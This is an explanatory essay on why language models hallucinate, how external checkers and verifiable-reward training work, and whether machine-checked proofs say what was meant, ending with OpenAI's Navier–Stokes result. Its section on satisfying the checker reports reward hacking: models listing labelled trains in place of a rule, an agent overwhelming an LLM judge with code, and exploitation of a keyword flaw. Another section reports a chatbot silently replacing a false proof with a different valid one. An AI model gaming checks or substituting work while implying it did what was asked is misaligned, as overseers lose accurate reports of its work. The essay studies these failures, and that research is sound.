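The proof is valid, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often models hallucinate. It guarantees that each model fails on one question, whose correct answer was defined to differ from that model's output. Nobody has shown that models must fail in this way on questions about birthdays or medicines. The proof also counts any output that differs from f as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

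A second argument from Mohsin and his co-authors uses a real problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a language model got only finitely many of these cases wrong, someone could put the correct answers to those cases in a table, consult the table first and use the model for everything else. Together, the table and the model would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong infinitely often. Its error rate could still be tiny, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten of them among the first billion whole numbers. The argument also requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

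Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is nearly useless, but it shows that a model can avoid confident errors even though the impossibility results rule out one that is always right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same distinction, arguing that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain from those. The better a model can predict which of its answers are likely to be right, the fewer useful ones it has to withhold.

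### Signals of uncertainty

Models have some information about whether their answers are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could judge their own answers. GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model with rewards, but less so afterwards. Further training may therefore weaken the connection between a model's probabilities and its accuracy.

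The SimpleQA results give more direct evidence. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

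Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is another sign that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and correct answers from 71% to 61%, so about two thirds of the answers it withheld were wrong. The model would still score lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

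A related method, semantic entropy, generates several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Müller and colleagues point out that all such methods detect inconsistency, so they can miss an error that a model repeats. Muse Spark, for example, gave the same false election date twice.

The signals are also not strong enough, or models do not make enough use of them. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models abstained more often when the stated penalty for errors was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. They had been told the exact scoring rule, so the test's own incentives can't explain the result. A habit of guessing learned in earlier training would explain it, as would a poor ability to estimate their chances of being right.

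### How often current models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the test that Artificial Analysis added to its index, grew directly out of this debate. It put 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering to 36 models. The models had no web access and were told that abstaining was better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions wrongly.

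Models have improved greatly in a year. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 4.8 in 2025 and is now 67 on v1.1, even though this version dropped the questions that had become too easy. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right. By subtraction, it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. So when it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

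Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. The lowest rate, 4%, belongs to two versions of Gemini 4. Neither has one of the three highest overall scores, so neither can have got more than about 65% of the questions right, and they must have declined most of the others. The third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines a great deal. Fable 5.2 gets more questions right and the Gemini models decline more readily. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each error lost nine points instead of one, Fable's present answers would score −29.

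Rates of false claims also vary widely on longer tasks. In *AgenticFinBench*, where models use tools to handle financial requests, eight systems had a false claim in at least 16.5% of their responses, while four systems based on GPT models stayed at or below 3.1%. The benchmark counts a claim as a hallucination only if outside evidence refutes it, so these figures leave out claims that nobody could confirm or refute.

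Models also get easy questions wrong, and rare facts can hardly account for those failures. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time it is asked. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. A model that answers a question correctly on most attempts evidently has the information.

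### What is left for grounding to explain

Nothing in the theorem refers to meaning, so it would also apply to a person who had read the same text and had to produce birthdays in the same way. Understanding what a birthday is doesn't enable someone to work out a stranger's.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, blame models' confident falsehoods on missing grounding. They argue that a transformer only continues text, using probabilities that reflect how common a pattern is rather than whether a statement is true. It therefore cannot detect when it lacks a fact, and it continues with whatever text fits. In their view, better incentives would change the style of its answers but not this mechanism.

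This is partly right, since nothing in next-token prediction compares a statement with the world. But "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and a model can learn when to produce it. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model might learn abstention as a pattern but deny that it could determine when abstaining is appropriate. GPT-5-mini determined this imperfectly but far better than chance. Their experimental evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it eliminated false answers. This shows that an external check works, but not that missing grounding caused the errors, because such a check can catch errors whatever their cause.

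A better argument for grounding starts from the theorem itself. Under the bound, a model that cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones will generate errors, but the bound does not explain why the model can't tell them apart. Sometimes the data contain no pattern, as with birthdays. In other cases, the data contain a pattern that the model represents badly. Kalai and his co-authors give the example of old models that used only two words of context at a time. Such a model cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" at the end of "She lost it and was completely out of…", because it no longer has access to "She". A model without grounding might fail in a similar way on questions about physical objects or places, where the text contains enough clues but a learner needs some experience of the world to use them. Invented references could be another example. A reader takes a citation to refer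 to a particular article that either exists or does not, whereas a model may treat it mainly as a sequence of words with a typical form.

Grounding would also change what a learner can find out. The singleton bound takes the training data as given, but a person can ask a neighbor's birthday, and may get a puzzled look for stating it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, in "the school of hard knocks". A critic could fairly reply that these experiences are a kind of contact with the world, and that models need artificial penalties because they lack it.

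Missing grounding is therefore another plausible cause of some errors, but the effect of incentives is easier to measure. GPT-5-mini's understanding of the world was the same in both SimpleQA tests, yet one added instruction raised its wrong answers from 21% to 77%. Missing grounding might explain some of the 21%, but to find out how much, researchers would have to give a model more contact with the world without also giving it more facts.

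## What a check consists of and how it is used

People can use an external check without settling why models make errors. Suppose a chatbot has to give the date of the 2026 midterm elections. The specification states exactly what the answer must satisfy, in this case that it names the day of the elections. The external standard is the federal statute and the calendar. The checker is the program, procedure or person that accepts or rejects the answer by that standard.

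A crude checker might accept any answer that contains "November 3". It would reject "Tuesday, 3 Nov.", which is right, and accept "Election Day is November 4, so you can still request a ballot on November 3", which is wrong. The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of right answers that a checker rejects. The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, since one that rejects everything has no false positives.

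*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers used with language models. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Small choices in how a checker is set up can greatly change its results. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of right answers written in a different form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Tests of computer code tend to err by accepting faulty programs, because a faulty program can work on every input the tests try.

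Checking an answer also takes work, and the amount matters mainly in comparison with the work of producing the answer. Jason Wei gives examples across the range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but can be checked in a moment. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

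Preparation can make checking faster. Someone who has the answer key can mark a competition problem instantly, and someone who has written good tests can quickly check any number of programs. But an answer key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that can be checked as they stand from those that can be checked only with privileged information such as an answer key. A key is useful for training a model on old problems. Nobody had one for the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean could check that proof because it checks the steps and does not need the answer in advance.

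### What settles a claim

Rules determine whether a proof is valid and what a program outputs, so a machine can check both by form alone. The three-line derivation of the election date is an example of such a proof. For a program, the definition of the programming language fixes what each command does, so a computer can run the program and compare the result with the claimed output.

A proof checker does not understand the proofs it checks. If someone had replaced the name "zeta" with "giraffe" throughout the Riemann proof and the library it uses, Lean would still have accepted the proof. The man in Searle's Chinese room could also check proofs correctly, though slowly. A checker's simplicity makes it easier to trust. For this reason, TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* recommends relying on weak systems that handle only small steps rather than on powerful ones.

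A checker consults a record to find out whether a cited article exists or when an election takes place. An invented citation has the same form as a real one, so the form of a sentence doesn't show whether it is true. The record has to be accessible, complete and up to date. If a search doesn't find an article, the article may be invented or the database may be incomplete.

Checking a claim about what a drug does requires an experiment, and checking a forecast requires waiting for the outcome. No existing text contains the answer, so the check takes as long as the experiment or the wait. It can also be inconclusive. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, and it takes many forecasts to tell.

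On advice and matters of taste, people disagree about what makes an answer good. A checker can only measure whether an answer agrees with the judgement of a particular person or group, and its error rates depend on whose judgement counts as right. Developers often use other language models to grade such answers.

A single output can contain all of these kinds of claims. When a chatbot recommends a medicine, arithmetic settles whether it converted the dose correctly, a record settles whether the trial it cites exists, and an experiment settles whether the medicine works. Whether the benefit is worth the side effects depends partly on what the patient cares about. A program that checked only the arithmetic and the citation would leave most of the advice unchecked. People can sometimes restate a claim in a form with stricter rules, as when they translate a proof from prose into Lean.

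### Picking the right answer out of a hundred

Suppose a model gets a type of problem right only 5% of the time. If p is the chance that one answer is right and the answers are independent, the chance that n answers include at least one right one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent answers has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A perfect checker would find a right answer whenever there was one, so the model and checker together would succeed 99.4% of the time, more often than a model with no checker that was right 60% of the time.

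Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. The checker accepts 4.5 of the right ones and 9.5 of the wrong ones on average, so only 4.5 of the 14 accepted answers, or 32%, are right. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − ρ⁻) / [p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺]

The table shows what happens when either the model or the checker improves.

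| Model's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |

When right answers are rare, false positives are the checker's main problem, because it has so many wrong answers to reject. Making it accept every right answer hardly helps, while halving its false positive rate helps about as much as doubling the model's accuracy.

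The number of answers, n, does not appear in the second formula, so generating more answers does not make an accepted one more trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, even with unlimited computing power. On two sets of programming problems, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so resampling could not raise them to the level of a sufficiently strong model. When the researchers counted the harm from accepted wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

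Requiring answers to pass a second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 32% to 81%, provided the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated. Checkers often make related mistakes, however. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language models used as judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

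The 99.4% also depends on each attempt at each problem having a 5% chance of success. A model might instead solve one problem in twenty every time and the rest never. Its average would still be 5%, but a hundred attempts would be no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems and found many problems for which correct answers appeared only rarely. Taking the most common answer, a popular method that needs no checker, will usually miss these correct answers.

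### Guiding a search

Checkers can also act while a model is still working. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot guarantee that their answers are correct and should work with symbolic tools that can. In this arrangement, which he calls "LLM-Modulo", the model proposes an answer, the symbolic checker tests it, and the model tries again until the checker accepts. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* gives the example of Google's AlphaProof, which wrote Lean proofs for Mathematical Olympiad problems and tried again whenever Lean rejected one.

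Checking each step can save a lot of work. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Only 1.2% of complete proofs will be right, so on average the model would have to write about 87 proofs, or more than 1,700 steps, to get one that passes. If the checker tests each step as soon as the model writes it, and the model retries only the steps that fail, the model needs about 25 steps in total.

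This calculation overstates how well the method works, because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. The model or a person has to choose the direction, as Alpöge did when guiding Claude. The method also needs a checker for the task. Kambhampati expects it to work for planning and for writing programs, but the tools would have to be adapted to each application, and the approach does not suit chatbots, which have to answer questions about anything.

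### Training on verifiable rewards

Filtering and guided search leave the model itself unchanged. In training, the checker's verdicts change the model's parameters, so the model may later do better without the checker. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called this the new major stage of training in 2025. A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised, works as follows:

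1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and calculates A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive A become more probable and answers with a negative A become less probable.
5. The process repeats with other problems.

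If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. No one shows the model how to solve the problem or which part of an answer was good, so if it reaches the right result through bad reasoning, training makes the bad reasoning more probable too.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right 5% of the time gets at least one right answer in 34% of groups of eight. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, this falls to 0.8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal, and proposes adding outside structure, such as a curriculum, to make them learnable.

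A faulty checker can do much less harm in training than in filtering. The checker from the earlier calculation gives an average reward of 0.9 to right answers and 0.1 to wrong ones. The difference, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is 0.8. If the errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction, at 80% of full strength, and the errors roughly cancel out over thousands of updates. They can't cancel out in filtering, because the user relies on one particular answer.

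Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese open model, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when the rewards for only 30% were reversed.

Such gains need careful interpretation. When researchers trained a mathematical version of Qwen with random rewards, it gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. One explanation is that the model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers dispute this explanation, but 44 of the 46 training studies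 in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, so the doubt about how to interpret gains affects much of the literature.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) offers better evidence that the training works. It reports that Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, practised on 1,700 expert-built tasks, with hidden checks on many of the results. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training data, so the model could not have practised on them. On a benchmark of software projects that last several hours, longer than anything in training, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

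### New abilities or sharper old ones

It is less clear whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

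A made-up example shows how this can happen. An untrained model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because right answers to A come up more often and training reinforces whatever approach produced them. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 3.5% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 93% to 50% with 100 attempts.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems in a school mathematics benchmark. Of the 25 problems the untrained model had solved, 24 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve and does not expand it.

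Later studies found counterexamples. *KARL* (2026) reports that training raised a knowledge agent's best score, however many attempts it was given, and that the agent solved problems it previously had not. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through training on rewards.

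Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, because the result depends on what the model can do beforehand. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, mastery of every step was not enough. Some models did not improve at all because they never produced a complete solution that the checker could reward. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that training on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen solutions to problems with two, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan's result.

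The dispute is partly about how many attempts count as a fair test. As Yue and colleagues admit, even random tokens would spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts are allowed. It also matters whether the user has a checker, because a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless to someone who can't easily check a thousand answers. Even if training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, it lets people without a checker benefit from the one its developer used.

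### Transfer beyond the checker

The lack of a checker for many tasks would matter less if practice on checkable tasks improved everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one small base model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised competition mathematics with an exact checker. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the others without an answer key.

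| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics transferred well to code and more than doubled the conversation score. But training on chat raised that score much further, and using 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap. Part of the gain from mathematics may also be less impressive than it looks, because a base model has not yet learned to behave like an assistant, and almost any such training might teach it to give orderly answers. Another language model assigned the conversation scores.

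Most other studies of transfer cover only tasks that have checkers, and their results vary. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on algorithmic puzzles improved a small model's results in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, the opposite of Yin's result. Some apparent transfer comes only from learning the answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65% without practice on that benchmark. The score had already reached 55% after an earlier stage of imitation, largely because the model had learned to present its answers in a form the benchmark's checker could read.

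### Satisfying the checker but not the aim

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, including any wrong answers it accepts. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns more reward this way without getting better at the intended task, or while getting worse at it.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) showed models some trains, labeled by whether they went east, and asked for the rule behind the labels, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the submitted rule gave the right label for each train. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often submitted a list of the individual trains and their labels. The list passes, but it contains no rule that could label a new train. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues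 did not find the shortcut in GPT-4o or other models without this training, although these models also differ from GPT-5 in many other ways. A stricter checker, which requires the rule to hold when the same problem is presented in a different form, prevented the shortcut when used in training.

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent learned to insert increasingly complicated code into its actions in search tasks. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the actions, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a simple check on style stopped this.

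*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of such errors. According to one, training is robust to a checker's mistakes, and any hacking comes from the original model. According to the other, training amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two accounts by asking whether a model can trigger the error on purpose. In one experiment with arithmetic problems, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Error rates alone are therefore not enough to judge how dangerous a checker is, because a flaw that affects almost none of a model's answers at the start of training may affect nearly all of them by the end.

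Rewards can rise even while the checker accepts wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone. Two situations can have the same model, problems and checker, yet every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Because the checker gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any test based on that record would therefore report errors equally often in both. The remedy is to audit some accepted answers by a better standard. In their experiment with a language model, rewards rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the decline.

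*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) states that checkers are exact in mathematics and code and only proxies nearly everywhere else, which overstates how exact they are for code. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey sampled tasks from a leading software benchmark. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. It is much harder to get a wrong proof step past a proof checker, although the formal statement may still not express what its author meant.

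### Whether verifiability predicts progress

Wei and Karpathy both argue that AI advances fastest on some tasks because their results can be checked. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task easier to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

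In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that programmers used to be able to automate a task if they could specify its steps, whereas with machine learning they can automate it if they can verify the result, because a model can then practise. To practise, the model must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. Karpathy uses this to explain why models advance quickly in mathematics and code but lag in creative and strategic work.

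The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a striking success for this view, even though proofs lack Wei's last property. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Wei's main evidence is weaker. He observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular. If researchers mostly measure progress where checking is easy, they will mostly find it there, even if models improve just as fast elsewhere.

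Training data and investment are rival explanations for models' progress in domains where output is easy to check. Chess is equally checkable for every model, yet GPT-4 was much better at it than GPT-3.5. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy himself attributes this improvement to what developers put in the training data. In an April 2026 post reproduced by traeai, Karpathy added economics to his explanation, because expected revenue influences which tasks AI companies train on. Code is easy to check, plentiful online and valuable to sell, so models' rapid progress at coding cannot show which of these factors matters most.

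Checking answers makes it possible to reward a model for right ones, but the model improves on new questions only if they share a pattern with the ones it practiced on. A registry lookup can quickly verify anyone's date of birth, but practice on some people's birthdays would not help a model with other people's, since birthdays follow no pattern.

Isolating the effect of checking requires keeping the tasks the same and changing only the reward. Yin and colleagues did this on a small scale by training on mathematics with and without an exact checker, and the scores on MATH-500 differed by one point. This may be only weak evidence against Wei's law, because they trained for only 60 rounds and imperfect judges often fail later than that. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge's rewards began to diverge from real accuracy at around step 450. The main advantage of an exact checker may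 be that developers can train against it for much longer before the rewards stop tracking accuracy.

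## Machine-checked proofs and tested programs: does the result say what was meant?

When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People who ask for a proof usually also want to know whether that statement matches what they meant, and often whether the accompanying prose proof is right. Lean can't settle either question, because it receives only the formal text.

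These questions mattered less when mathematicians typed Lean code themselves, since they had to work out what every definition meant. The work was also slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, as he assumes, a person would need 132,800 hours for OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a 166-page paper from September 2026. An OpenAI model formalised it in 17 hours, though the comparison is loose because the amount of hardware is unstated. With this kind of translation by an AI system, which researchers call autoformalisation, a person can now obtain a finished formal proof without having read any of it.

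### How a wrong proof came back right

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem states that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is negative for such x. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1, and the factor x − 1 is itself negative there.

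They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It instead returned a proof based on the correct roots, which give the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so their product is nonnegative and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only the false proof and a message that its "Lean version" had passed would reasonably trust the false proof.

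In a second test, the chatbot replaced the written proof even though that proof was correct. The theorem was that for a symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The Lean proof skipped this step and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

Both results follow from the way such systems work. The model revises its draft until Lean accepts it, but nothing compares the draft with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This is convenient for someone who only wants to use a theorem, but not for someone who wants to know whether a particular argument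 works.

### When the formal statement says something else

If the formal statement itself is wrong, the check does not even establish the intended theorem. Another example from Bastounis and his co-authors shows how this can happen. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But the function in Lean's library that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

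Contradictory assumptions can be harder to spot. Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) are translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, by their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a list ordered by real part instead. No such list can exist, because some of the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none could come first. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, including both the entry's conclusion and its opposite. The proof compiled, and every language model that Mei and Douglas used as a judge accepted the statement as faithful.

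In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users. Meta reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the parts that succeeded were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments come from a discussion thread, not a systematic audit. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

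### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, released on September 8, 2026, raises both questions at once. The equations describe the flow of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

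The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement in 2000. A solution must prove one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth flows without an external force stay smooth forever, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. A and C could both be true, because flows might always stay smooth without an external force and still blow up under a suitable one.

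OpenAI proved C and D, the two statements in the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that smooth solutions can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. In the proof, the fluid begins at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

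The construction starts with a flow and defines the force f as whatever is left over when that flow is put into the equation. Any flow satisfies the equation with some force, so it is easy to get a blow-up this way. The hard part is keeping f smooth, because the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity go to infinity along with the speed and must cancel precisely.

The formal statement appears to match the official one. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, describes its main results in the terms of C and D. People have to judge the match, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Fefferman, who is as well placed as anyone to say what the official text means, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

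But the official text was broader than the question most specialists had in mind, which was whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without a force designed to make it blow up. In Howlett's September 21 article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre agrees that the Clay problem is settled but says, "The most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind OpenAI's proof, defends the version with a force because every known fluid is under some external force.

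Fefferman's text openly offered C and D, and OpenAI reports that it assigned them to some groups of agents and A and B to others. Howlett's claim that the language model found and exploited a loophole in the question therefore overstates the model's role.

### Why the force is hard to remove

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proved that a flow with two of the main features of OpenAI's flow cannot blow up without a force. First, the velocity averaged around the vortex's axis grows at particular rates, which differ between directions. Second, the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis inside a small, shrinking core.

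Their proof depends on the difference between smooth and analytic functions. A smooth function has derivatives of every order. An analytic function is more rigid, since its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region. A force that is zero everywhere, however, is analytic. When the force is analytic, the velocity is too at each moment before the supposed blow-up, so the symmetry in the core extends to the whole surrounding region. Constantin and his co-authors then show that a symmetric flow with these growth rates keeps a finite speed.

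The theorem rules out keeping OpenAI's flow and simply removing the force. It covers only constructions that keep both features, so someone might still find a variant that drops one of them. Howlett overstates the result by reporting it as proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a force.

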